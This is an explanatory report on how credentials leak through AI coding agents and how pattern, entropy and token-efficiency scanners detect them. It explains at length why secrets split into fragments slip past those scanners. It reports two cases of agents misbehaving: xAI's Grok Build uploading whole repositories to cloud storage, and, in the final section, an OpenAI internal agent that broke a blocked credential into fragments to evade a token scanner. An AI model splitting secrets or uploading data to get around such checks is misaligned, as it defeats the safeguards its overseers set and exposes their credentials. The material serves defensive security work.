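# Detecting leaked secrets in AI agent code and output: pattern and entropy scanners, LLM scanners, and secrets split into fragments

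## What is a leaked secret, and where do AI agents leak them?

Secret scanning means searching code, configuration files, logs and messages for credentials that should not be there. A secret is a value that grants access to a system, such as a password, a token, a private key, or an API key (the string a program sends to identify itself to an online service). Anyone who has the value can usually use it, because most services check only the value and not who sends it. A secret has leaked once it is somewhere unauthorized people can read it.

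Secrets can leak without an attacker. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had kept credentials to several highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public repository on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. A researcher at GitGuardian, a security firm that scans public code year-round, gave the warning.

GitGuardian's annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), divides secrets into two groups. Specific secrets have a format that ties them to a known service, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters. Generic secrets, which include most passwords and home-made tokens, follow no standard format.

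A secret scanner is a program that reads text and flags anything that looks like a secret. Pattern scanners match the text against patterns that describe known secret formats, entropy scanners flag strings whose characters look random, and many products do both. Some also run a validity check with the issuing service to see whether the secret still works.

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands, editing code and calling outside services. The result of each step goes back into the model before the next. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is an agent for programmers. A session is all of an agent's messages, commands and file changes on one task. An agent generally needs a credential to query a database or deploy a website, so secrets routinely pass through sessions.

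### Counting a scanner's errors

Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 files, of which 100 contain a secret. The numbers are invented.

| | File contains a secret | File contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real (here, 80 out of 200, or 40%). Recall is the share of real secrets that raise an alert (80 out of 100, or 80%). The base rate is the share of scanned items that contain a secret (1%).

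Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same scanner reads 10,000 files of which only 10 contain a secret, it will find about 8 of them and raise about 121 false alarms, so its precision falls to roughly 6%. Recall stays at 80% but is harder to measure. Checking the alerts is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires a second method of finding the secrets that the scanner missed.

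### Where an agent can expose a secret

Programmers keep code in folders called repositories. A program called git records each repository's full history as a series of saved changes called commits. The oldest kind of leak is a key written into source code, committed, and pushed to a public site. Deleting the key afterwards does not help much, since the earlier commit still contains it. Traditional scanners were built to find these leaks. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes tools such as GitHub Advanced Security as highly effective at finding known credential patterns in source code and version history. If a key has a known format, these tools work as well on an agent's commit as on a human's.

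Agents have also introduced new kinds of files that can hold secrets. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024, and the configuration files for these connections often hold keys in plain text. Some popular setup guides tell users to put the key there. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the firm detected them. Other secrets sit in the instruction files that an agent reads at the start of every session, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The security company Radware notes in *The New .env* that the scanners most teams rely on do not yet watch these files. All of these files are plain text, so teams could close part of the gap by pointing existing scanners at them.

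Configuration files can also leave the developer's machine in published packages, without passing through a code repository. The security firm Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, and found 428 that included a local Claude Code settings file. TechTalks reports that 33 of those files, about one in 13, held live credentials.

Secrets can also leak through command lines, tool calls, logs and chat replies, which are further from what traditional tools cover. The session's record includes any password typed in a command or passed as an argument in a tool call, the structured request an agent uses to invoke another program. If the agent prints a configuration file to find out why a connection fails, the file's entire contents enter the transcript, and a key in it can then reach a log, a saved conversation or the agent's reply. People can also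 expose secrets. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, gives the example of a developer who pastes a failing request into the chat with the key still in it. It also recounts how a researcher caught xAI's Grok Build agent uploading whole repositories to cloud storage, including a dummy key and password he had planted as a test. A scanner that checks only the repository does not inspect that traffic.

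People also leak secrets outside code. In GitGuardian's data on incidents inside companies in 2025, 28% arose entirely in Slack, Jira and similar tools, so scanning the code more thoroughly would not have found them. Only 4% involved a secret that appeared both in those tools and in code.

Pull requests, in which a programmer or agent proposes changes for others to review, contain descriptions, comments and attachments as well as code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a leak that the firm Glow Labs found. Developers had asked agents to prove that an interface fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, which the agents were not using, so some posted their screenshots in public repositories instead. The images contained billing records and unreleased features, not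 keys. But a screenshot of a settings page showing a key would leak the same way, and a text scanner would miss the key unless other software first extracted the text from the image.

### How much leaks

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The increase would be about 20% if measured against the firm's original 2024 total of 23.8 million, which appears in Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025). GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and recounted every year back to 2021, which makes the years easier to compare. The recount lowered the 2024 total by about a tenth, to about 21 million, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*.

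GitGuardian's most widely noted finding is that commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for public commits overall. GitGuardian counted a commit as assisted if the optional "Co-Authored-By" line at the end of its message contained the email address of a known AI tool. If a developer removes that line, the commit is counted in the comparison group instead.

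The report describes 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a credential, but it looks like a count of secrets per commit, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%. A commit with five keys would then count five times. The report defines the baseline as all public commits in one passage and human-only commits in another. The monthly rate for assisted commits peaks in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. The annual figure is higher, but an annual average cannot exceed its highest month, so the two figures must rest on different counts.

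Even with perfect counting, the comparison would not show that the agent caused the leaks. The label applies to the whole commit, so it does not show who typed which line. In the instruction files that Radware studied, a person had typed in the key in more than 80% of cases. From April 2025 on, assisted commits also had about twice as many lines as the others. If every line were equally likely to contain a secret, they would leak twice as often, which would account for nearly the whole gap. The people and projects may also differ. GitGuardian observes that developers who come to programming through AI tools favour ready-made online services such as the database host Supabase, and a project that connects to more services has more keys that could leak.

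By December, the leak rate for assisted commits had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for humans, while monthly use had grown from 22 commits in January to 2.16 million. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with a new Anthropic model, but says changes in the surrounding workflow may explain it instead. Shorter commits could also be a factor, but GitGuardian says in one place that assisted commits had shrunk to normal length by then and in another that they remained larger.

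GitGuardian's data do not show whether coding tools cause more leaks, because its report does not compare the same developers on similar work with and without the agent. The data therefore do not support the claim in *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, that coding tools had doubled the rate of leaks. They also do not establish GitGuardian's own view that leaks "ultimately reflect human decisions".

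### Passwords in saved approvals

In one case from November 2026 the cause is easier to trace, because the agent's own software writes the secret to disk. Claude Code asks permission before it runs most commands, and the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The program then saves a rule in a file named `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Sometimes the rule is a general pattern. Sometimes it is the exact command, and then any password in the command goes into the file with it. An invented example:

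`Bash(PGPASSWORD=blue-kettle psql -h db.example.com)`

The file should stay on the developer's computer. Claude Code adds it to a list of files that git ignores, but that list is stored on one machine and is not part of the project, according to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*. Someone who copies the project to another computer, or turns a folder into a repository later, can publish the file without noticing.

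The security firm Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of the file in the first days of November. The fullest account is iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Those copies held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. A wider search, which also covered older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts, found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Larger files were much more likely to contain secrets. According to *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026), one in ten files above 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those below 500 bytes, as one would expect if approvals pile up over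 months of use.

Apiiro judged the credentials by format and context without testing them, as Menow's *Claude Code* points out, so some may have expired or never worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. A few days later, GitGuardian published a separate count, which Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) summarises. GitGuardian found 31,088 credentials in everything pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including what developers had since deleted, and 5,343 of them worked when detected. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and was down to 959 in October. GitGuardian said it did not know why.

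People disagree about who is at fault. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that developers must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from git when it creates it. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences. According to Infobae, it found every secret inside a rule in the exact format that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, a commit that changed the file also listed Claude as co-author.

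Apiiro also ran two widely used open-source scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files. According to iTnews, Gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215. Per-file recall was therefore about 50% for Gitleaks, 57% for TruffleHog, and 81% for the two together. Only 300 files were flagged by both scanners, and 607 were flagged by just one. These recall figures are probably too high, because they leave out any secret that Apiiro itself missed, and a file with three passwords counts as caught if a scanner flags one of them. Precision can't be calculated without the number of false alarms in the other 103,000 files.

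According to Apiiro, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, scanners missed these secrets because they look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, whereas a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line", like `blue-kettle` above. Apiiro and GitGuardian both sell secret-detection products, so each has a commercial interest in large totals and in the failures of free tools. That is a reason to repeat the scanner test independently, but the explanation is easy to check against the example.

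The database passwords in Apiiro's files were written out whole, but scanners missed many of them because they had no known format. Scanners can also miss a key with a known format if it is split across two lines, two files, or two messages in the same session. Such a key is a split secret, and its parts are fragments. A scanner that can detect the complete key may miss both halves, and a better list of formats will not help until something puts the halves back together.

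## How do pattern and entropy scanners find secrets?

A scan is a chain of tests, each of which leaves less text for the next. Tools differ in the order and skip some steps, but a full chain looks roughly like this:

1. Cut the input into pieces.
2. Search each piece for keywords.
3. Match regular expressions against the pieces that contain a keyword.
4. Measure how random each match looks and drop the ones that look ordinary.
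5. Drop known placeholders and other exceptions.
6. Ask the issuing service whether the secret still works.
7. Raise an alert.

### Keywords and regular expressions

TruffleHog cuts its input into chunks and passes each one to a set of detectors for different kinds of credential. A detector runs its regular expressions only if one of its keywords appears in the chunk. Early versions searched the chunk separately for each keyword, so search time grew with the length of the text multiplied by the number of keywords. Truffle Security's *making trufflehog faster with aho corasick* describes switching to the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the keywords in one pass. This cut a single-threaded scan of GitLab's large repository from 630 seconds to 176. The company timed its own product, on a version that is now old, but the algorithm explains why a scanner can add many rules without slowing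 down much.

A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings. Amazon's documentation for its cloud service, AWS, uses the dummy access key ID `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`. The rule file *gitleaks.toml*, which also covers GitLab's own tokens, has this expression for such IDs:

`\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`

`AKIA` matches those four letters exactly. `[0-9A-Z]` matches any one digit or capital letter, and `{16}` means exactly 16 of them. Each `\b` marks a word boundary, so the match can't start or stop in the middle of a longer run of letters and digits. The dummy ID matches because it is `AKIA` followed by the 16 characters `IOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`. The prefix makes accidental matches rare, since a random string of 20 digits and capitals has about a one in 1.7 million chance of starting with `AKIA`.

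Many services issue keys without a prefix, so the rule has to check the surrounding text as well. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, give the example of Strava, a fitness service whose keys are 40 lower-case letters and digits. Git's commit IDs also fit that description, so a scanner also requires the word "strava" within 40 characters of the match. Checking for a nearby word can still produce false positives. TruffleHog once reported `add-a-file-using-the-`, part of a GitLab help page's address, as a GitLab token because it had a suitable length and the word "gitlab" was nearby.

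Generic secrets have no fixed format, so a rule for detecting them has to rely mostly on the surrounding text. Gitleaks' *generic.toml*, a test configuration in the tool's source package, contains such a rule. It matches a word like "key", "token", "password" or "auth", followed within a short distance by an equals sign or similar, and then by 10 to 150 letters, digits, dots, hyphens, underscores or equals signs. Many harmless settings also match, so the scanner needs another test to separate them from secrets.

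### Measuring randomness

The usual test is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string's characters are distributed:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c, and the sum runs over each distinct character in the string. The result is in bits per character.

The word `password` has eight characters. The letter s appears twice and contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The six other letters appear once each and contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits apiece, or 2.25 bits together, so the total is 2.75 bits. The invented string `q7Rz0LmX4bTw9KcE` has 16 different characters. Each contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits, so the total is 4 bits.

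The formula ignores the order of the characters, so `drowssap` scores the same as `password`. A string of n characters can't score higher than log₂ n, so shortening a string lowers its maximum score. The last two strings in this table come from Basak and colleagues, and the scores follow from the formula.

| String | Characters | Entropy | Highest possible at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `password` | 8 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
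| `x7Kq2mZp` (invented) | 8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` | 20 | 3.68 | 4.32 |
| `q7Rz0LmX4bTw9KcE` (invented) | 16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| `ThisIsAReallyLongString` | 23 | 4.09 | 4.52 |
| A random-looking string | 47 | 4.12 | 5.55 |

The random eight-character string scores only a quarter of a bit higher than `password`, and the scores in the last two rows differ by only 0.03. Basak and colleagues report the phrase as slightly higher of those two, but in either order no limit could usefully separate them.

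Scanners still have to set a limit. The defaults in Yelp's *detect-secrets 1.5.0* (2024), an open-source scanner, are 4.5 for strings in base64 (an encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols) and 3.0 for hexadecimal strings. The second limit is lower because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols, which caps the score at 4. Gitleaks uses 3.5 for generic secrets, according to *Rare Not Random*, a post by the tool's creator. Limits can also vary by rule, and the maintainers revise them. For example, openSUSE's changelog for Gitleaks records a higher limit for a Google Cloud rule in April 2025.

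These entropy limits exclude short strings. A string needs at least 23 different characters to exceed 4.5, so the base64 test in detect-secrets can't flag a 20-character AWS key ID. The tool has a separate detector for those. A string needs at least 12 different characters to exceed 3.5. The generic rule in Gitleaks' test file accepts values of 10 characters, but its entropy limit of 3.5 excludes every value of 10 or 11 characters.

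The rule's regular expression matches `PGPASSWORD=blue-kettle`, from the saved approvals example, because the variable name contains "password". But the invented password, `blue-kettle`, has an entropy of 2.66, which is below the limit, so the rule rejects it. A lower limit would catch the password but would also flag many ordinary settings. The documentation for IBM's edition of *detect-secrets* describes the same trade-off.

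detect-secrets works around this problem with a keyword detector, which flags a value based only on the name of the variable that holds it. It can catch weak passwords, but only if the variable's name is on its list. For example, Yelp says the detector misses `login = "hunter2"`.

### Newer tests

Entropy counts single characters, so a scanner can improve on it by looking at pairs, or bigrams. In English text and ordinary code, "th" and "er" are common, while "q7" is rare. The source code of *guardy 0.2.4*, adapted from the scanner ripsecrets, lists 488 bigrams for its randomness analysis. detect-secrets has an optional "gibberish detector", a small statistical model trained on internet standards documents. Yelp leaves it off by default because it would discard secrets that look like words, such as the password "password". CredSweeper, built by Samsung engineers, calculates two kinds of entropy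 and feeds both into a machine-learning model along with other features.

Betterleaks, a successor to Gitleaks, uses a different measure, rarity, as its main filter, on the idea that secrets are rare in human writing. Rarity is not quite the same as randomness. The tool's author, Rice, also created Gitleaks and now heads secrets scanning at Aikido Security. *Betterleaks launches as Gitleaks creator’s faster open-source successor for secrets scanning* (VPN Central, 2026) dates version 1.1.0 to 5 March. Betterleaks measures rarity with a tokenizer, the program that divides text into units, called tokens, for a language model. Byte-pair encoding builds the tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pairs in a large body of text. As a result, common words become single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into many short ones.

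Rice divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and calls the result token efficiency. The word `password` is a single token, so it scores 8. An invented GitHub-style token in *Rare Not Random* has 24 characters and breaks into 22 tokens, so it scores 1.1. Betterleaks generally keeps candidates that score below 2.5. This especially helps with short random passwords. One six-character example has an entropy of only 2.58, far below the Gitleaks limit, but it breaks into four tokens and scores 1.5. Rice acknowledges that the test does badly on passwords like "password123" and on passphrases, so it probably wouldn't catch `blue-kettle` either.

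### Placeholders and validity checks

The dummy AWS key matches the AWS rule, and programmers copy it into tutorials and tests. A scanner therefore needs a list of exceptions, called an allowlist. One project's *gitleaks config* lists `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, so the scanner discards that match. Other filters skip files full of harmless random-looking strings, or values that contain dictionary words. In detect-secrets, a developer can also exempt a single line with a comment. An exemption can hide a real secret, so the tool has an option that scans only the exempted lines for someone to review.

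To check whether a candidate secret is valid, the scanner usually sends it to the issuing service in a harmless request. Betterleaks rules can include this request, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. If the service accepts the secret, the alert is almost certainly real and urgent.

A rejection is harder to interpret, because the string may never have been a secret or may be a key that someone has already revoked. Many candidates can't be checked with any service. Boost Security's *Gitleaks rules* lists the services that Boost can check, including Dropbox, GitHub and Slack, but a password for an internal database doesn't belong to any of them. Checks also require network access, which adds unpredictable delays, so Truffle Security switched them off for its speed test.

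Some tools have an option to report only the secrets that pass verification, such as "only verified" in detect-secrets. This raises precision but greatly lowers recall. With such a setting, about ten in eleven of the secrets that GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files would have raised no alert, including any live ones that the firm could not test.

### How well the tools do

Basak and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, testing five open-source and four proprietary tools on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public GitHub repositories that its makers selected with 761 regular expressions. Two people labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets, of which 4,457 were distinct.

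The study measured recall in two ways. Under the lenient measure, a tool had to report a secret at least once in a repository. Under the strict measure, it had to report every occurrence with the correct commit, file and line, information a developer needs for a full clean-up. Two tools didn't report enough detail for the strict measure. "Commercial X" is a product whose vendor didn't want its name published.

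| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall (at least once) | Recall (every occurrence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| Commercial X | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% | – |
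| Whispers | 416,516 | <1% | 38% | 1% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | <1% | 67% | – |

No tool combined high precision with high recall. GitHub's scanner raised few alerts, and three-quarters of them were correct, but it missed most of the secrets. SpectralOps found two-thirds of the secrets, but most of its 1.5 million alerts were false.

The researchers then examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each tool. False alarms came mostly from loose regular expressions, which flagged strings such as "testpassword", and from entropy tests that mistook commit IDs for keys. Better rules could prevent some of the misses. ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although the HTML files in SecretBench contained 1,337 real secrets. Whispers looked for the word "key" or "token" at the end of a string, but it often appeared elsewhere. TruffleHog had no rules for some services.

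Gitleaks' 88% recall is probably too high. SecretBench was assembled using Gitleaks and TruffleHog, according to *AssetHarvester* (2024), so secrets that both tools miss were less likely to be included. AssetHarvester, which traces how values move through a program, found 86 secrets that SecretBench lacked. Such gaps also distort precision, because Basak and colleagues counted any alert without a match in SecretBench as false. In *AssetHarvester*'s own comparison, all nine tools had recall below 41%.

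The mix of secrets matters at least as much. Private keys, which have an unmistakable header line, make up 38% of the real secrets in SecretBench. Basak and colleagues note that cryptographic keys were also the most commonly exposed secrets in Meli and colleagues' 2019 GitHub scan. Passwords make up just 1% of SecretBench. Gitleaks found 99% of the distinct private keys but 56% of the authentication tokens. TruffleHog found nearly all the database addresses but only 17% of the passwords. On Apiiro's Claude Code files, which contain many database passwords, Gitleaks caught only about half of the secrets.

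The study is also three years old and tested the tool versions current in 2022 and early 2023. Gitleaks, for example, can now decode hexadecimal, base64 and URL encoding before it checks for matches.

Rice's more recent tests of Betterleaks used CredData, a public dataset of labelled strings from real repositories. With the token efficiency filter, the whole scanner, including its regular expressions, had 87% recall and 91% precision. Replacing only that filter with an entropy filter lowered recall to 69% and precision to 89%. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* and other sources give a recall of 98.6% for token efficiency, against 70.4% for entropy, but these figures are for the filters alone, applied to strings already selected using the dataset's labels.

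Rice had a stake in the result, and he chose the cutoff of 2.5 after looking at the data he then tested it on. He couldn't get the dataset's official scoring program to work, so he used one that Anthropic's Claude wrote for him, though he published the code. The precision figure also depends on the share of the dataset's labelled strings that are real secrets, which is 22%. If only 1% were real and the scanner made errors at the same rates, precision would be about 27%.

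These methods are hard to beat when a provider has fixed the format of its secrets. The two most precise tools in the 2023 comparison, GitHub's scanner and Gitleaks, both relied on regular expressions for specific services. The calculations are also fast. *Rare Not Random* reports that the entropy test takes about 5 millionths of a second per string and token efficiency takes about 12, and that the regular expressions take up most of the running time. Gitleaks scanned the full histories of 15 repositories in 46 minutes on an ordinary Mac, with no per-file charge.

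The results are also easy to check. Apart from the validity check, the same rules applied to the same text always give the same alerts. A sample alert in Gitleaks' *README.md* lists the matched string, the rule, the entropy score, the file and the line. The string is `cafebabe:deadbeef`, and its score of 2.61 is below the generic limit. It triggered an alert because a rule for one product matched the name of the variable in front of it. A developer who disagrees with the alert can find that rule and change it.

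Pattern and entropy scanners work on unbroken strings. Yelp lists "multi-line secrets" first among the things that detect-secrets won't prevent.

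## Why do these scanners miss a secret that has been split?

A program can use a complete secret even when the text a scanner reads never contains that secret in one piece. The split is usually unintentional and comes from ordinary ways of writing code and sending text.

### How secrets come apart

Programs often build a value from parts. A programmer who has to keep lines short may write a long key as two quoted strings joined by a plus sign, so the full key exists only when the program runs. In *Sniffing for Codebase Secret Leaks with Known Production Secrets in Industry*, Ding, Khakshoor and colleagues (2020) allowed for such breaks. They wrote patterns to search their company's code for secrets whose values they already had, and the patterns tolerate spaces and a few stray characters inside each value. They had not yet evaluated the tool, so they don't report how many secrets contained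 such breaks.

Line wrapping also splits long values. Many programs that produce base64 text start a new line every 64 or 76 characters. Private keys normally come in this form, but scanners still catch them because the header line alone triggers an alert. A long wrapped token has no such header. Some scanners also check one line at a time, so they can't match anything that continues on the next. Mishra (2026), who developed the small open-source tool GitHub Autopilot, reports in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* that it checks the added lines of a change this way.

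Some credentials have two parts from the start. An AWS access key consists of an ID, such as `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, and a 40-character secret key with no prefix, and a program needs both. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, GitHub's scanner reports such a pair only if both parts are in the same file. A project that publishes the ID in one file and the secret key in another therefore leaks a working credential without triggering an alert. GitHub accepts this because requiring the pair reduces false alarms. Mishra measured a similar effect in TruffleHog, which found none of the AWS key IDs that stood alone in a file and all of them once the secret key was there too.

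Gitleaks (2025) added rules of this kind in version 8.28. A rule can now require a second match within a set number of lines or columns of the first. Both matches must be in the same block of text, and each part must match its own regular expression. The feature doesn't join the parts before checking them.

A secret can also be split over time. A scanner that checks each commit receives only the lines that changed. If one commit adds the first half of a value and a later commit adds the second half on another line, neither change contains the whole value. An agent's tool calls can divide a value into even smaller pieces, because an edit command may contain only the few characters to insert. Scanning the finished file would then find the complete key, but scanning the log call by call would not, because each call contains only part of it.

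Chat services usually send a reply in pieces while the model is still producing it, so a scanner that checks each piece on arrival may get only a few characters at a time. Tokenizers break unfamiliar strings, such as keys, into more tokens than ordinary words, so a service that sent every token separately would deliver a key in many small pieces. Services may group tokens, but a scanner still has to hold back some of the reply to examine a secret whole, which delays the text for the reader.

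Finally, scanners split some secrets themselves when they cut large inputs into blocks. They usually deal with this by letting the blocks overlap. In a 2023 version of TruffleHog, documented in *sources* (2023), each block has 10 kilobytes of its own and 3 more that it shares with its neighbour, so any secret of up to 3 kilobytes appears whole in at least one block. Nearly all secrets are far shorter, although a 4,096-bit RSA private key, at about 3,200 characters, is slightly too long. According to its source code, *keyhog-scanner 0.5.40* also joins the end of one block to the start of the next and scans that strip separately, which adds about 2 kilobytes of text per join. This works because the position of each cut is known, which isn't the case when a programmer has divided a key between two files.

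### Why patterns fail

A regular expression describes characters that stand next to each other. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* gives this one for a common type of GitHub token:

`ghp_[a-zA-Z0-9]{36}`

A match needs the four-character prefix followed by exactly 36 letters or digits, 40 characters in all. Splitting the token makes every fragment shorter than 40 characters, so none can match. Only the first fragment can contain the prefix, and if the cut falls inside the prefix, no fragment does.

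The same thing happens to the dummy AWS key ID when code joins it from two strings:

`"AKIAIOSFOD" + "NN7EXAMPLE"`

The AWS rule requires 16 capitals or digits after `AKIA`. The first string has only six before the quotation mark, so the match fails. The second string doesn't contain `AKIA`.

Adding rules that match half a secret would not solve this. A rule for the first half of a GitHub token could still use the prefix, but a rule for the second half would have to accept any string of 20 letters and digits, so it would also match many names in ordinary code.

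Gitleaks often doesn't run the relevant regular expression on the second half of a split token. Its source code in Debian's *detect.go* shows that it handles each block of text separately and skips any rule whose keywords are absent from the block. If the second half of a GitHub token is in another file, that file lacks the keyword `ghp_`, so Gitleaks doesn't try the GitHub rule there. The entropy test doesn't catch the fragment either, because Gitleaks calculates entropy only for text that an expression has already matched. Its decoding step doesn't join separate pieces.

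Mishra shows that a single character can make a fixed-length rule miss a key. The experiment generated keys from each scanner's own rules and placed them in typical lines of code. In GitHub Autopilot, the rules for Google Cloud keys and for keys to SendGrid, an email service, missed every key that ended in a hyphen. Both rules require a word boundary at the end of the key, and there is no boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark. The rules couldn't leave off the hyphen and match the rest because they require a fixed length. If the last character of a SendGrid key is random, about one key in 64 ends in a hyphen. Mishra did not test split secrets, and lists values assembled by templates among the cases still to study. But a fragment is missing many more characters than one, so a fixed-length rule is even less likely to match it.

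Rules with a flexible length can do better. In the same experiment, three rules that set only a minimum length matched between 84% and 89% of the keys ending in a hyphen, but reported only part of each key. Basak and colleagues quote a rule for keys to the payment service Stripe that accepts anything from 10 to 32 characters after the prefix. The first fragment of a Stripe key can therefore raise an alert if it contains the prefix and at least 10 of the characters that follow. Generic rules can also catch a fragment if its variable name contains a word like "key" or "token".

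Comparing text with a list of known secrets can fail for the same reason. Ding and colleagues designed a scanner for new commits that stores only hashes of the company's secrets, which avoids keeping a second copy of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a value, and recovering a long, random secret from its hash is impractical. The scanner divides each commit into units, hashes each one and checks whether the result is on its list. Half a secret has a completely different hash from the whole, so the scanner finds no match.

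### Why entropy fails

Short strings can't score high on entropy, because a string of n characters scores at most log₂ n bits. It reaches that maximum when no character repeats, since each character then makes up 1/n of the string and contributes (1/n) log₂ n bits. Repetition lowers the score because a character that occurs c times contributes (c/n) log₂(n/c) bits, less than the (c/n) log₂ n that c different characters would contribute.

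A 40-character string can therefore reach at most 5.32 bits, and a 20-character string at most 4.32. Halving the length lowers the maximum by one bit, because log₂(n/2) = log₂ n − 1. The base64 limit of 4.5 in *detect-secrets* lies between these two maximums, so a 40-character key can raise an alert but neither 20-character half can.

Amazon's documentation includes a dummy secret key to go with the dummy ID. The table shows the entropy of the whole key, each half of it, and four invented names of the kind programmers use.

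| String | Characters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY` | 40 | 4.66 |
| `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDEN` (first half) | 20 | 4.12 |
| `G/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY` (second half) | 20 | 3.88 |
| `jwtPublicKeyFromDisk` | 20 | 4.22 |
| `exportMonthlyPdfJobs` | 20 | 3.98 |
| `maxRetryBackoffDelay` | 20 | 3.78 |
| `customerBillingQueue` | 20 | 3.65 |

The whole key scores above the limit of 4.5, and both halves score well below it. A limit low enough to flag both halves (under 3.88) would also flag `jwtPublicKeyFromDisk` and `exportMonthlyPdfJobs`. A limit just under 4.12 would catch only the first half and would still flag `jwtPublicKeyFromDisk`, which scores higher than either half.

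The second half scores low partly because it contains the word "EXAMPLE". Half of a real key would score slightly higher, since 20 random base64 characters average about 4.04 bits, but that is still within the range of ordinary names. `jwtPublicKeyFromDisk` has unusually few repeated letters, and most names would score lower. However, a large project has thousands of names and perhaps a handful of secrets, so even if only one name in 50 exceeded the limit, false alarms would far outnumber real fragments.

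Splitting is less effective at hiding hexadecimal secrets, because detect-secrets uses an entropy limit of only 3.0 for them and 20 random hexadecimal digits average about 3.4. Each half of a 40-digit key would usually raise an alert. But many commit IDs and file checksums look the same and would also raise alerts, so a reviewer would have little reason to connect the two halves.

Betterleaks replaces entropy with token efficiency, which doesn't have this ceiling because half of a random string breaks into tokens about as finely as the whole. However, *Rare Not Random* applies the measure only to strings that a regular expression has already matched, so a fragment that matches no expression is never measured. A scanner could measure every short string instead, but it would then also flag commit IDs and checksums.

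### Why validity checks fail

As Semgrep notes, scanners generally send a string to the issuing service for a validity check only if it looks like a secret, so they never validate a fragment that matches no pattern.

A scanner with a flexible rule may match a fragment and send it to the service to check whether it works. The service will reject it with the same error it gives for an invented string, because a fragment alone isn't a valid key. If the team has set the scanner to report only verified secrets, it will then drop the only alert that might have led someone to the rest of the key.

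Credentials that come in pairs, such as an AWS key ID and its secret key, have the same problem. TruffleHog checks an AWS key by sending Amazon a request for the account it belongs to, according to Truffle Security's *Introducing TruffleHog v3*. AWS requires the sender to sign this request with the secret key, so a scanner that has found only the ID can report it but can't tell whether anyone could use it.

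A scanner can't practically find a split secret by joining fragments and testing every combination, because there are too many. A project with 1,000 short strings has 999,000 ordered pairs, each requiring a separate login attempt at an outside service, and a secret in three pieces would need almost a billion attempts. The requests would also send the service many unrelated strings, some of them perhaps secrets for other systems. A validity check is useful once another method has identified which pieces belong together.

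### When the scanner causes the split

Ordinary formatting and file layout can split a secret, but an agent or a person can also split one to get past a scanner that has blocked it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that an internal agent, blocked by a token scanner, had broken the credential into fragments so that the scanner would not detect it.

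That is one incident at one company, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its agents do this. But it shows that the frequency of split secrets can depend on which scanner is running, whether the scanner blocks the work, and how persistently the agent looks for another way to finish, so researchers can't measure it once and rely on the result.

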